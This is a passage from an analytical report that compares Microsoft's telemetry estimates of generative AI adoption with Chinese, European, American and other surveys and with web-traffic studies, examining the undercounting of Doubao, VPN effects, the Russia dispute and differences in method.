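| What the figure counts | People |
|---|---|
| Any generative AI product, used within six months (CNNIC, June 2026) | Over 700 million |
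| AI-native apps, used within one month (QuestMobile, May 2026) | 499 million |
| The Qwen or DeepSeek app, used within that month (calculated from QuestMobile's figures) | 167 to 297 million |
| Tracked services, used by people aged 15 to 64 (Microsoft, first quarter of 2026) | About 160 million |

At least 202 million people therefore used an AI-native app but neither Qwen nor DeepSeek. A few of them may have used ERNIE Bot or another tracked service, but most probably used Doubao. This group alone is larger than Microsoft's estimate of 160 million AI users in all of China. Microsoft's estimate is not far below the lower estimate for Qwen and DeepSeek, so its method may have worked reasonably well for the services it tracks but missed Doubao, the most popular one.

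The totals also cover different periods. Someone who tried a chatbot once in February counts in CNNIC's June total but not in QuestMobile's for May. Microsoft probably averages monthly shares, so its method is closer to QuestMobile's. CNNIC's longer period may explain much of the difference between 499 million and 700 million, but not the difference between QuestMobile and Microsoft.

AIport attributes much of the undercount to AI inside larger apps, such as Yuanbao within the messenger WeChat and Baidu's assistant within its search and map services. CNNIC found that 41.4% of generative AI users had used an assistant built into their phone or other mobile device, and 22.8% had used an AI feature inside another mobile app. But 86.0% of generative AI users had used a generative AI app, so at most 14%, or about 84 million people, had used generative AI only in other ways, including on websites.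 Leaving out built-in AI therefore explains at most 84 million of the gap of roughly 440 million users between CNNIC's total and Microsoft's in December 2025.

Chinese users' reliance on phones creates a different problem. Almost all internet users in China go online by phone, while only about a third use a desktop computer and about a third a laptop. Microsoft's mobile scaling factor relies on web traffic, but only 33.7% of generative AI users had used a web version. People who use DeepSeek in its app load no web pages, so web traffic is a poor measure of their number.

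The error could be large even for services on Microsoft's list. Suppose 8% of working-age people use a tracked service on a computer. Microsoft's formula then gives a total of 16.8% with a mobile scaling factor of 1.2, and 26.4% with a factor of 2.5, which is close to the ratio of app users to web users in CNNIC's survey. These inputs are invented because Microsoft has not published the ones it uses for China.

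Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, could also distort the estimates. A person in Shanghai who uses a VPN to reach ChatGPT may appear to be in Singapore or Japan. AIport raises this problem for China, Russia and Iran but gives no figures. VPN use probably explains little of China's gap, because more than 90% of generative AI users there choose a Chinese model first, according to a CNNIC survey reported by China Daily (2025). That leaves fewer than 52 million people who choose a foreign model first, and many of them presumably use Chinese tools too.

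VPNs could distort the estimates for the countries where these users seem to be more than the estimate for China. Suppose a small country has 3 million Windows users, 40% of whom use AI. If 100,000 people abroad use AI through VPN servers in that country and Microsoft counts them there, the share rises to 41.9%. Losing the same 100,000 people would barely change the estimate for China. This error depends on how Microsoft assigns devices to countries, which Misra and colleagues do not explain. In their later study of American counties, they used internet addresses, which VPNs change.

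China is so large that its estimate affects the averages for groups of countries. Replacing its 16.3% with the survey figure of 42% would raise the world share for late 2025 from 16.3% to about 21%, and the Global South's from 14.1% to about 20%. The gap between North and South would fall from 10.6 points to less than 5. This smaller gap is not a fair estimate, because it combines a survey for China with telemetry for everyone else, and surveys might raise the North's figure too. But Microsoft's account of a large and widening divide depends heavily on an estimate for China that omits the country's most popular chatbot.

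The trend in Microsoft's estimate for China is as doubtful as the level. The estimate rose by only one point between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while QuestMobile's count of people using AI-native apps grew by 85% in the year to May 2026, from about 269 million. The slow growth in Microsoft's data probably reflects which services people chose more than how many people used AI.

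### China's jump after DeepSeek's launch

Misra and colleagues present DeepSeek's launch in January 2025 as proof that telemetry can detect changes quickly. They found that China's AI User Share rose from 8% to 20%, equivalent to about 117 million more users.

CNNIC's survey supports the timing and rough scale of this jump. CNNIC estimated that the number of users rose from 249 million in December 2024 to 515 million in June 2025. Microsoft's figure started much lower but also at least doubled. Part of Microsoft's increase could come from people who were already using AI. Anyone who had used Doubao in 2024 and tried DeepSeek in February 2025 would have looked like a new user, because Microsoft could not see the earlier use.

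Misra and colleagues also conclude that DeepSeek's launch accelerated AI adoption worldwide. They chart only China and the United States, and the US share stayed at around 25% even though DeepSeek became the top-rated free app in Apple's American store. Most Americans who tried it had probably already used ChatGPT or another tracked service, so they did not raise the US share. China's 12-point rise alone would have added about 2.2 points to the world share. Worldwide adoption could therefore have accelerated even if the launch had no effect outside China.

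Pooling data from late 2024 onward would explain why the same paper gives China only 15.4%. If the share was 8% from November to January and 20% from February to June, the eight-month average is 15.5%.

Pooling does not fully explain the 16.3% that Microsoft published two months later. If the share had stayed at 20% until the end of the year, the average since November 2024 would have been 17.4%. For the average to be 16.3%, the share must have fallen to about 17% in the second half of 2025. If Microsoft had stopped pooling and 16.3% describes only recent months, the share fell even further. Yet Microsoft's January table lists a 0.9-point gain for China, and CNNIC's total grew by 87 million over the same six months.

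A shift from DeepSeek to Doubao would explain these conflicting results. People who moved from DeepSeek to an untracked service would have disappeared from Microsoft's data while remaining in CNNIC's. By May 2026 Doubao had almost three times as many monthly users as DeepSeek. But Microsoft could also have changed its adjustments for computers or phones between the paper and the January report. Monthly figures for China calculated with one method would settle the question.

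### What DeepSeek's market shares mean

In January, Microsoft gave DeepSeek's "market share" as 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but did not define the market. The figures could be shares of AI users, of visits to AI services, or of something else. These shares can differ because people often use several tools. If 60% of a country's AI users visit DeepSeek and 60% visit ChatGPT, each has a 60% share of users, but their shares of visits cannot add up to more than 100%.

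Whatever the definition, 89% cannot describe the whole Chinese market. Only 26% of people who used AI-native apps in May 2026 used DeepSeek's. The period Microsoft covered ended five months earlier, but a fall from 89% to 26% in that time is implausible. The 89% figure is much more believable as DeepSeek's share of the tracked services on Windows computers. If DeepSeek accounts for 89 of every 100 users of those services, counting a person once for each service they use, then adding Doubao with 2.9 times as many users as DeepSeek, as it had in May, would reduce DeepSeek's share to about 25%.

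High market shares can also represent few people. If Microsoft's figures are shares of AI users, multiplying them by AI User Share gives DeepSeek's reach among everyone of working age:

| Country | DeepSeek's market share | AI User Share, second half of 2025 | DeepSeek users among working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
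| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |

For China, this comes to about 141 million people, close to the 130 million monthly users QuestMobile counted for DeepSeek's app. The dates and age ranges differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it fits the idea that Microsoft's data captures DeepSeek use fairly well but misses Doubao use.

Microsoft explains DeepSeek's popularity in these countries by its price and by restrictions on American services. Both explanations are plausible, but VPNs probably inflate DeepSeek's measured share there, because people often need to hide their location to use ChatGPT but not to use DeepSeek. Suppose a country has 100 AI users, of whom 30 use DeepSeek and 70 use American chatbots. If 30 of those 70 appear to be abroad, DeepSeek's measured share rises from 30% to 43%, the figure Microsoft gave for Russia.

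The shares also exclude people who use DeepSeek's models through other services. Anyone can download these models and build on them. The city of Hangzhou, for example, has a virtual tourist guide that runs on DeepSeek, which visitors can use without going to DeepSeek's site.

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is "2 to 4×" higher than in other regions. The report does not make clear whether this compares use per person or DeepSeek's share of AI users. If 12% of AI users in West Africa and 4% of those in the Global North used DeepSeek, its share would be three times as high in West Africa, but use per person would be similar, at about 1% of working-age people, because AI use is much less common in West Africa. The "other regions" cannot include China, where DeepSeek's reported share is far higher than in Africa.

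The African figures are based on little data. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* singles out Ethiopia and Uganda in reporting Microsoft's results. Both countries have so little traffic that Microsoft gives them a regional average for AI User Share, and splitting such a small sample by chatbot makes the estimates even less reliable.

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's growth in Africa partly to promotion by Chinese companies, including partnerships with Huawei and integration with telecom services. For this it cites Bloomberg reporting and an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, rather than its own data. Such partnerships could spread a chatbot, but Microsoft mostly observes Windows computers, so it would not directly see people using a version of DeepSeek preinstalled on a Chinese phone. To measure the partnerships' effect, researchers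 would need phone data from before and after each one began, preferably with similar countries for comparison.

### The dispute over Russia

Microsoft estimated Russia's AI User Share at 8.0% in the second half of 2025. According to AIport, Anton Gorelkin, a member of the Russian parliament, objected that Microsoft had withdrawn from the Russian market and had very little telemetry left there. He doubted that the company could draw meaningful conclusions from the remaining data.

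This objection is stronger than the one about missing local services. Microsoft tracks Alice (from the Russian search company Yandex), GigaChat (from the bank Sber) and a smaller Russian assistant. It misses some use of Yandex's AI, such as the features inside Yandex Browser, but the Russian data has no omission as obvious as Doubao in China.

Russia's position in the ranking also looks odd. Its estimate is slightly below Kenya's and Kyrgyzstan's, although its economic output per person is about seven times theirs. Kazakhstan, with a similar income to Russia, has an AI User Share of 13.7%. Lack of internet access cannot be the reason, since Misra and colleagues' figures imply that about 94% of Russians are online. Restrictions on American chatbots probably reduce AI use in Russia, but they also push people toward VPNs, which would make some of the remaining use appear to come from other countries.

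A shortage of telemetry can make the estimate too low as well as imprecise. If many Russian computers no longer contact Microsoft, Russia will appear to have fewer computers than it does, which lowers its device factor and its AI User Share.

If Microsoft detected only half of the Windows devices in the worked example's invented country, the device factor would drop from 0.64 to 0.36 and AI User Share from 36.2% to 21.4%, even if the devices it still detected were representative. The same problem could affect China. Neither Gorelkin's objection, as AIport reports it, nor Microsoft's reports give the number of devices missing in Russia, so the size of the error there is unknown.

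In Microsoft's technical paper, published before the January ranking, Misra and colleagues warned that telemetry was limited from Russia, Iran and "partly China", and asked readers to keep these gaps in mind when looking at individual countries. AIport replies that Microsoft still draws broad global conclusions from the data without correcting for the gaps.

The criticism is fair, particularly for DeepSeek. The January report omits the warning about specific countries and includes only a general remark that no metric is perfect. It names China, Russia and Iran among the places where DeepSeek is strongest, so much of that finding comes from the countries where Microsoft trusts its data least. Even the technical paper's country table lists Russia's share as 7.61% without noting that the data is limited.

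## Comparison with surveys of individuals

Surveys avoid two of the problems with Microsoft's estimate for China, because people can report using any chatbot on any device. But respondents can misremember, and samples can include too many keen internet users. Most surveys find more AI use than Microsoft does, by amounts that vary widely between countries.

### Europe

Europe offers the best comparison. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union (EU), coordinates an annual household survey that national statistical institutes carry out with common questions. They first asked about generative AI in 2025, when the question was whether people had used any generative AI tool in the last three months to create content such as text, images, code or videos, with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Midjourney among the examples. About 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU answered in person,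 by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). The average of about 12,000 people per country is enough to keep random sampling error to roughly one percentage point.

Most countries ran the survey in the second quarter of 2025 and asked about the months just before it, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), so Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025 are the closest match. The country results below come from the Lisbon Council's *People who used generative AI tools (2025)*, which reproduces Eurostat's data but wrongly describes it as covering the last three months of 2025.

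| Country | Eurostat, 2025 | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56.3% | 45.3% | +11.0 |
| Denmark | 48.4% | 26.6% | +21.8 |
| Finland | 46.3% | 25.6% | +20.7 |
| Ireland | 44.9% | 41.7% | +3.2 |
| Netherlands | 44.7% | 36.3% | +8.4 |
| Greece | 44.1% | 17.7% | +26.4 |
| Portugal | 38.7% | 22.4% | +16.3 |
| Spain | 37.9% | 39.7% | −1.8 |
| France | 37.5% | 40.9% | −3.4 |
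| Czechia | 35.4% | 26.0% | +9.4 |
| Germany | 32.3% | 26.5% | +5.8 |
| Hungary | 29.6% | 27.9% | +1.7 |
| Poland | 22.7% | 26.4% | −3.7 |
| Italy | 19.9% | 25.8% | −5.9 |
| Romania | 17.8% | 15.3% | +2.5 |

Eurostat published results for 33 countries, and Microsoft has estimates for 27 of them. Across those 27, Eurostat's figure is 7.5 points higher on average. It is lower in only six: Italy, Poland, France, Bulgaria, Spain and Serbia. Using Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 would reduce the average difference to 5.5 points.

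The Spearman correlation between Eurostat's ranking and Microsoft's is 0.64. Norway comes first in both, and Romania and Turkey come last, but the rankings agree much less in between. Greece is seventh in Eurostat's ranking and 25th in Microsoft's. Without Greece, the correlation is 0.72.

The EU totals are closer than the figures for individual countries. Microsoft's estimates for the 22 EU members it covers have a population-weighted average of about 30%, compared with Eurostat's 33% for the whole EU. Microsoft's figure is higher than Eurostat's in four of the five most populous members (France, Italy, Spain and Poland), which offsets much of the shortfall elsewhere.

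But these comparisons flatter Microsoft, because Eurostat's age range includes people aged 65 to 74, only 7% of whom had used generative AI. A rough adjustment removes them:

E = (T − w × e) ÷ (1 − w)

Here E is the rate of AI use among people aged 16 to 64, T is Eurostat's published rate, w is the share of people in the survey's age range who are 65 or over, and e is their rate of AI use. If w is about 15% and e is 7%, the EU's rate rises from 33% to 37%. Using the same values for every country increases the average difference from Microsoft's estimates to about 12 percentage points. Microsoft's estimate would then be higher than the adjusted survey rate only in Italy, Poland and Bulgaria.

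### The largest disagreements in Europe

Microsoft's estimates for Denmark, Germany, Poland, Czechia, Italy, Finland and Bulgaria were all between 25.4% and 26.6% in the first half of 2025. Eurostat's figures for the same countries range from 19.9% in Italy to 48.4% in Denmark. By the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimates for all seven had risen by 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points.

Blending each country's data with the global average could produce this pattern. Suppose that Eurostat's figures for Denmark and Poland are right, that phones and computers carry equal web traffic in both countries, and that both have a device factor of 1. Microsoft's formula would then reproduce Eurostat's figures if 28.2% of Danish Windows users and 12.1% of Polish ones used AI. But if the global average were 13% and each country's own data had a weight of 10%, the final estimates would be 26.9% for Denmark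 and 24.1% for Poland, a gap of less than 3 points compared with 26 in Eurostat's figures.

Without the countries' opt-in rates, this does not prove that blending is the cause. Some of the similarity may also be due to chance, because Taiwan, Jordan and the United States had estimates in or very near the same narrow range.

Microsoft's estimate for Denmark is almost certainly too low. In Eurostat's survey, 27.2% of people in Denmark used generative AI for work (Euronews, 2026), which is more than Microsoft's 26.6% for use of any kind. In Finland, 25.1% used it for work, almost as many as Microsoft's total of 25.6%. Misra and colleagues described Denmark as "underperforming" for its income, but it had the highest rate in the EU in Eurostat's survey.

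Greece is harder to explain. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others* (Yanatma, 2025) reported that 41% of people there used AI for private purposes and 16% for work, compared with 28% and 27% in the Netherlands. If most private use in Greece happens on phones, Microsoft would have to infer it from web traffic and could easily miss much of it. But Eurostat did not publish device data with these figures, and Greece may also have an unusually low device factor.

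In Italy, Microsoft's figure is higher than Eurostat's largely because the two cover different age ranges. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, around half of young Italians use generative AI, but fewer than 20% of those aged 25 to 64 do. If young people make up about 15% of Italians aged 16 to 64, at most about 25% of that age group use it, slightly below Microsoft's 25.8%. The rough adjustment gives 22%.

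The two sources agree best in some of the poorer countries. Microsoft's estimates for Romania, Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Turkey and Bulgaria are all within 4 points of Eurostat's. Since Microsoft's figures for the Nordic countries are much too low by comparison, they understate the gap between rich and poor parts of Europe:

| | Eurostat | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Norway, Denmark, Finland and Sweden | 48.3% | 32.2% |
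| Average of Bulgaria, Romania, Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Turkey | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| Gap | 29.0 points | 13.8 points |

Microsoft's low estimate for China, by contrast, probably exaggerates the gap between the Global North and South.

Eurostat's survey has errors too. In Hungary, 29.6% of people said they had used generative AI, but only 2.1% reported private use, 1.3% work use and about 1% use in formal education. Together these account for less than 5% of people, even if no one gave more than one purpose. Microsoft's estimate of 27.9% suggests that the overall figure is roughly right and the figures for purpose are too low, perhaps because most users did not answer those questions.

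### Newer European surveys

Eurostat's survey cannot show how fast use is growing until Eurostat releases a second year of results. Its database held only the 2025 results when the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE) imported it on July 20, 2026, according to EIGE's *Individuals* (2026). The 2026 results may appear soon, since Yanatma reported the 2025 results in late December 2025.

Two other surveys give a rough indication, although neither matches Eurostat's question. The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer, conducted in February and March 2026, found that around 40% of EU citizens used generative AI at least weekly. Among those already using it, 69% said their use had increased over the past year, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*.

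Microsoft's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 average about 35% across the 22 EU members it covers, again weighted by population. The Eurobarometer figure is higher, even though it requires weekly use and Eurobarometer surveys have no upper age limit. The Eurobarometer figure suggests rapid growth since Eurostat's survey a year earlier, when 33% had used generative AI at any time in three months, but some of the increase probably comes from differences in wording and sample.

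The European Central Bank surveys about 20,000 people in 11 eurozone countries each month about their finances and work. *AI makes its way into the office* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the share of workers in this survey who used AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Eurostat found that 15% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work in 2025. If about 60% of people in that age range have jobs, this is roughly 25% of workers, close to the bank's 26% for 2024.

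The bank's survey suggests much faster growth than Microsoft's EU average, which rose from about 30% to 35% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The two are only roughly comparable because the bank's figures cover a longer period, exclude people without jobs and may include AI that is not generative. Still, blending may have slowed the growth of Microsoft's estimates for Europe.

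### The United States

American surveys also show more AI use than Microsoft's data does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask about generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of several thousand Americans aged 18 to 64, and weight the answers to match official population statistics. They describe generative AI to respondents as a type of AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. They ask separately about use at work and outside it.

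In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming reported that 54.6% of respondents used generative AI in August 2025, up from 44.6% a year earlier. In February and March 2025, the Pew Research Center asked the narrower question of whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and 34% of 5,123 American adults said they had.

| Source | Period | Ages | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
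| Real-Time Population Survey | August 2024 | 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI at work or elsewhere | 44.6% |
| Pew | February to March 2025 | 18 and over | Has ever used ChatGPT | 34% |
| Microsoft | First half of 2025 | 15 to 64 | Visited a tracked service, with adjustments | 26.3% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | August 2025 | 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI at work or elsewhere | 54.6% |
| Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | 15 to 64 | Visited a tracked service, with adjustments | 28.3% |
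| Microsoft | First quarter of 2026 | 15 to 64 | Visited a tracked service, with adjustments | 31.3% |
| Microsoft | Second quarter of 2026 | 15 to 64 | Visited a tracked service, with adjustments | 33.0% |

Pew's figure looks closest to Microsoft's partly because it includes Americans aged 65 and over, only 10% of whom had used ChatGPT. They make up a little under a quarter of adults, so the rate among adults under 65 was about 41%, which is 15 points above Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025.

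Pew counts people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, which raises its figure, but leaves out people who use only other chatbots, which lowers it. It recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, so it is less likely to attract heavy internet users than an ordinary online panel. The Real-Time Population Survey, which uses an ordinary online panel, may therefore overstate AI use, but even Pew's figure is much higher than Microsoft's.

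Microsoft's estimates are closer to the surveys' on growth than on the level of adoption. The share of users in the Real-Time Population Survey rose by 22% in relative terms in the year to August 2025. In its January 2026 report, Microsoft estimated that the number of American AI users had grown by 25% since October 2024, a period of slightly more than a year. If Microsoft misses roughly the same proportion of users each time, its growth rate can be about right even though its estimate of the share is too low.

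### South Korea, Japan and poorer countries

In South Korea's official survey of internet use, 33.3% of people in 2024 said they had used a generative AI service, up from 17.6% in 2023. Microsoft's growth figures imply that about 17% of working-age South Koreans used AI in October 2024, about half the official figure. The official survey asks about any past use, which would explain part of the gap. But it also includes children and older people, who probably lower its figure.

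The survey is also evidence that South Korea's rise began early, since the share of respondents who had used generative AI had almost doubled by 2024, before the Studio Ghibli trend and the release of GPT-5.

Japan's communications ministry found a similar early increase. According to its 2025 *White Paper on Information and Communications*, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended in March 2025, up from 9.1% the year before. Microsoft estimated 16.7% for the first half of 2025. The ministry asked about past use rather than recent use, so its 26.7% could be consistent with Microsoft's estimate if a little over a third of the people who had tried generative AI were not using it in a typical month.

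The ministry's results for other countries show how much the choice of sample can affect the estimate. In the same online survey, 59.2% of respondents in Germany, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China had used generative AI. Eurostat's figure for Germany in 2025 was 32.3%, and the official Chinese figure for December 2024 was 17.7%. The online survey's inclusion of past use and the different age ranges partly explain these differences, but the 27-point gap for Germany suggests that the online survey reached too many people interested in technology.

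Suppose 30% of a country's people are heavy internet users, and 60% of them use AI, compared with 20% of everyone else. The true rate of AI use is 32%. If heavy internet users make up 80% of an online panel, the survey will find a rate of 52%. Weighting the answers by age, sex and region would not correct this if heavy internet users are more likely to use AI than other people of the same age, sex and region.

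Online survey samples are less representative in poorer countries, where Microsoft's estimates most need checking. Ipsos, a polling company that runs online surveys in about thirty countries, describes its samples in countries such as India and South Africa as more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Online surveys also leave out people without internet access. If 30% of a country's people are online and 60% of those internet users use AI, the national rate is 18%, but an online survey would give 60%.

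Surveys in which interviewers visit people at home would avoid this. Eurostat's survey shows that official statisticians can add a question on AI to an existing survey, and many poorer countries already run household surveys on other subjects. The poorest countries in Eurostat's comparison, such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, are still much richer and better connected than most of sub-Saharan Africa, so Microsoft's close match with Eurostat's survey does not show that its regional average for Ghana or Nigeria is right.

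### Why surveys and usage data differ

Some differences between the two methods raise the survey's figure or lower Microsoft's, while others work in the opposite direction.

| Difference | Effect on survey figures | Effect on Microsoft's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | Higher when the question covers three months or any past use | Lower if Microsoft averages monthly shares |
| Age range | Lower when the survey includes older people | Could be higher or lower, because telemetry includes people outside the age range |
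| Online panels | Usually higher | None |
| Memory | Could be higher or lower | None |
| AI built into other products | Lower when people do not recognize it as AI | Lower, because Microsoft probably does not track most of it |
| Chatbots outside the 19 tracked services | Little effect, if people report them | Lower |
| People who use AI only on phones | Little effect | Could be higher or lower, because Microsoft estimates them from web traffic |
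| People who use AI on both phones and computers | None, because each person answers once | Higher, because Microsoft probably subtracts too few of them |
| Visits without any use of AI | None | Higher |
| Refusal to take part or share data | Could be higher or lower | Moves toward the global average where many people refuse |

If Microsoft averages monthly shares, the survey's longer reference period alone could explain a large difference. Suppose 20% of a country's people use AI every month, and another 15% use it in only one month of the quarter, split evenly among the three months. A survey that asks about the last three months would find that 35% had used AI, while the monthly average would be 25%. This 10-point difference is larger than the average gap between Eurostat and Microsoft before the age adjustment, although the true number of occasional users is unknown.

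A longer period cannot explain why the gap is 22 points in Denmark and only 3 in Ireland, unless occasional use is far more common in Denmark. It also does not explain why Microsoft's total for Denmark is lower than the survey's figure for work use alone. Differences between countries in opt-in rates, devices and web traffic are more likely causes.

Telemetry avoids reporting errors that can make surveys overcount or undercount AI users. Someone who asked a chatbot one question ten weeks ago may forget it, while someone who last used one five months ago may think it was more recent. People may also exaggerate their use because AI seems modern, or conceal it because their employer or school forbids it.

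The wording of Eurostat's question could lower its result, because Eurostat asks about creating content "like text, images, programming code, or videos". Someone who uses ChatGPT only to look things up may answer no, but Microsoft's method would count them as a user.

Microsoft probably subtracts too few of the people who use AI on two devices, which inflates its estimates and makes the gap with surveys more surprising. Either other errors in Microsoft's estimates more than offset this inflation, or the surveys are too high. The first explanation is more likely for countries such as Denmark and Finland, where the Eurostat results come from large surveys that national statistical institutes conducted using several interview methods.

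### What each can measure

Surveys can connect AI use to people's age, education and work. In Eurostat's survey, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, and the share fell steadily with age. The share was 49% among people with a high level of education, 26% with a medium level and 22% with a low level. The gap between men (35%) and women (30%) was much smaller.

Some of these patterns vary by country. Women used AI at least as much as men in Estonia, Slovenia, Lithuania and Croatia, and in Ireland people with a low level of education used it most, according to a second Euronews story (2026). Many of them may be young and still in school, since students were the leading users in all 25 EU countries with data. Microsoft's national estimates cannot show such differences because they contain no information about individual users.

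Surveys can also show why people do not use AI. In Eurostat's survey, 64% of non-users gave as their main reason that they did not need it, 14% that they did not know how to use it, 9% that they did not know it existed, and 7% that they were concerned about privacy or security. If everyone who did not know how to use AI or had not heard of it started using it, the EU's rate would rise from 33% to about 48%.

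These answers complicate Microsoft's explanation that infrastructure, skills and government policy determine which countries lead. Colin van Noordt, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, told Yanatma that adoption usually follows a country's general digital skills, but that many countries with strong AI policies on paper still have low rates. Van Noordt added that many people do not know what to use AI for. A person who says "I don't need it" may have considered AI and rejected it, or may never have seen a use that would help them. Eurostat's categories do not distinguish between the two.

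Usage data is better than surveys for following rapid changes. Microsoft released its estimates for the first quarter of 2026 about five weeks after the quarter ended, while Eurostat did not publish its figures on use in early 2025 until late that year. Telemetry can also show monthly changes, such as the jump in China after DeepSeek's launch, which an annual survey would record only as growth over the year.

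Telemetry also covers many more countries than the 33 in Eurostat's survey, and it can be repeated each quarter without new interviews. But its accuracy is uneven, as the figures for Denmark, Greece and France show. For comparisons within Europe, Eurostat's survey is the better guide to how many people use generative AI, despite its age and its faults in countries such as Hungary.

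## Comparison with web traffic and AI companies' own user data

Web traffic records and AI companies' logs provide two more checks on Microsoft's estimates, but converting visits, messages or accounts into numbers of people requires separate assumptions.

### World Bank estimates from web traffic

World Bank economists have published two studies of generative AI use based on web traffic. Liu and Wang's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* came out in 2024. A journal has since published it, but its data still end in March 2024, according to the blog post *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* (2026). Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, extended the data to mid-2025 and to 60 tools, including Doubao, which Microsoft does not track. Their data come from Semrush, which estimates website visits from panels of internet users, tracking codes and server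 logs.

They rank countries by monthly visits to ChatGPT per internet user, which is the product of two other figures:

Visits per internet user = (ChatGPT users ÷ internet users) × (visits ÷ ChatGPT users)

In the Netherlands, 42.7% of internet users visited ChatGPT in April 2025, an average of 8.2 times each, which gives 3.5 visits per internet user. In Malta only 36.4% visited, but they averaged 12 visits each, so Malta ranks higher, with 4.4 visits per internet user.

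| Country (World Bank rank) | Visits per internet user | ChatGPT users among internet users | Microsoft's AI User Share, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (1st) | 5.7 | 75.2% | 58.6% |
| Luxembourg (2nd) | 4.6 | 52.7% | No estimate |
| Malta (3rd) | 4.4 | 36.4% | No estimate |
| Lithuania (4th) | 4.3 | 46.3% | 21.0% |
| Denmark (5th) | 3.7 | 42.4% | 26.6% |
| Norway (6th) | 3.5 | 39.2% | 45.3% |
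| Netherlands (7th) | 3.5 | 42.7% | 36.3% |
| Andorra (8th) | 3.4 | 32.8% | No estimate |
| United States (25th) | 2.4 | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Greece (30th) | 2.3 | 33.5% | 17.7% |

Misra and colleagues criticized the 2024 ranking for placing Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top. They suspected that a few heavy users or unreliable data explained the result. This is a fair criticism of any measure based on visits. If a traffic panel has 50 members in a tiny country and one of them opens ChatGPT 300 times a month, that person alone adds 6 monthly visits per internet user to the country's estimate, compared with 0.006 in a panel of 50,000.

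Small countries still place suspiciously high in the newer ranking. Andorra went from 0.5 to 3.4 visits per internet user in a year, probably in part because its sample is small. Liu and colleagues warn that VPNs distort the figures most in small and offshore economies. Luxembourg's figure is also inflated because nearly half of its workers live across the border, and their visits from the office count towards its total even though they are not counted among its internet users.

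Microsoft's minimum of 2 million people excludes most of these countries, but the two rankings still differ for larger ones. Lithuania is fourth in the World Bank's ranking but was 41st in Microsoft's. Five of Microsoft's top ten (the UAE, France, Spain, the United Kingdom and Qatar) are missing from the World Bank's top 30. The difference is smaller than it looks for France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Dividing ChatGPT traffic by the number of internet users gives about 2 visits per user in each, just below Greece's 2.3.

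The discrepancy is more serious for the UAE. Microsoft estimates that AI use is more than twice as common there as in the United States, but the UAE had at most 2.3 visits per internet user, no more than the United States had. Phone apps could explain some of this gap, since Semrush captures only part of their traffic. VPNs could also explain some of it, if many UAE residents browse through servers abroad.

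Denmark and Greece do much better in the World Bank's data than in Microsoft's, as they did in Eurostat's survey. Because two very different methods produced this result, Microsoft's estimates for both countries are probably too low. Finland's case is less clear because 28.9% of its internet users visited ChatGPT, which is closer to Microsoft's 25.6% than to Eurostat's 46.3%.

The World Bank's gap between rich and poor countries is much wider than Microsoft's:

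| Income group | ChatGPT users among internet users, April 2024 | April 2025 | Visits per user, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.3% | 24.3% | 8.0 |
| Upper middle | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.8 |
| Lower middle | 3.9% | 4.7% | 8.2 |
| Low | 0.3% | 0.7% | 12.4 |

China accounts for much of the low figure for upper-middle-income countries. It has about half of the group's internet users, but ChatGPT is not officially available there. Without China, the group's rate would be about 11%, still less than half the rate in high-income countries. Microsoft's figures imply a smaller gap, with internet users in the Global South about three-quarters as likely to use AI as those in the North.

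The true gap may lie between the two. Web traffic misses many people who use ChatGPT only in its app, and they are probably more common where few people own computers. Microsoft's minimum device factor, by contrast, can make its estimates for the poorest countries too high.

Liu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT users in poorer countries visit it about as often as users elsewhere, or more often. They suggest that the few users in low-income countries are unusually motivated, and that some may ask questions on behalf of others. These countries therefore rank slightly higher by visits than they would by users.

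### A second estimate from web traffic

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses web traffic to count people instead of visits. Its *How people are using GenAI chatbots* divides the number of monthly visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by the whole population, counting anyone who visits more than one of the three only once. The data come from Similarweb and cover 37 countries up to March 2026.

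By this measure, average use rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore led throughout, rising from 36% to 63%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Semrush's April 2025 figure for ChatGPT alone, 75.2% of Singapore's internet users, because nearly everyone in Singapore is online. Semrush may count a person's phone and laptop as two users. Estimates from two companies that measure web traffic can therefore differ by tens of percentage points for the same country.

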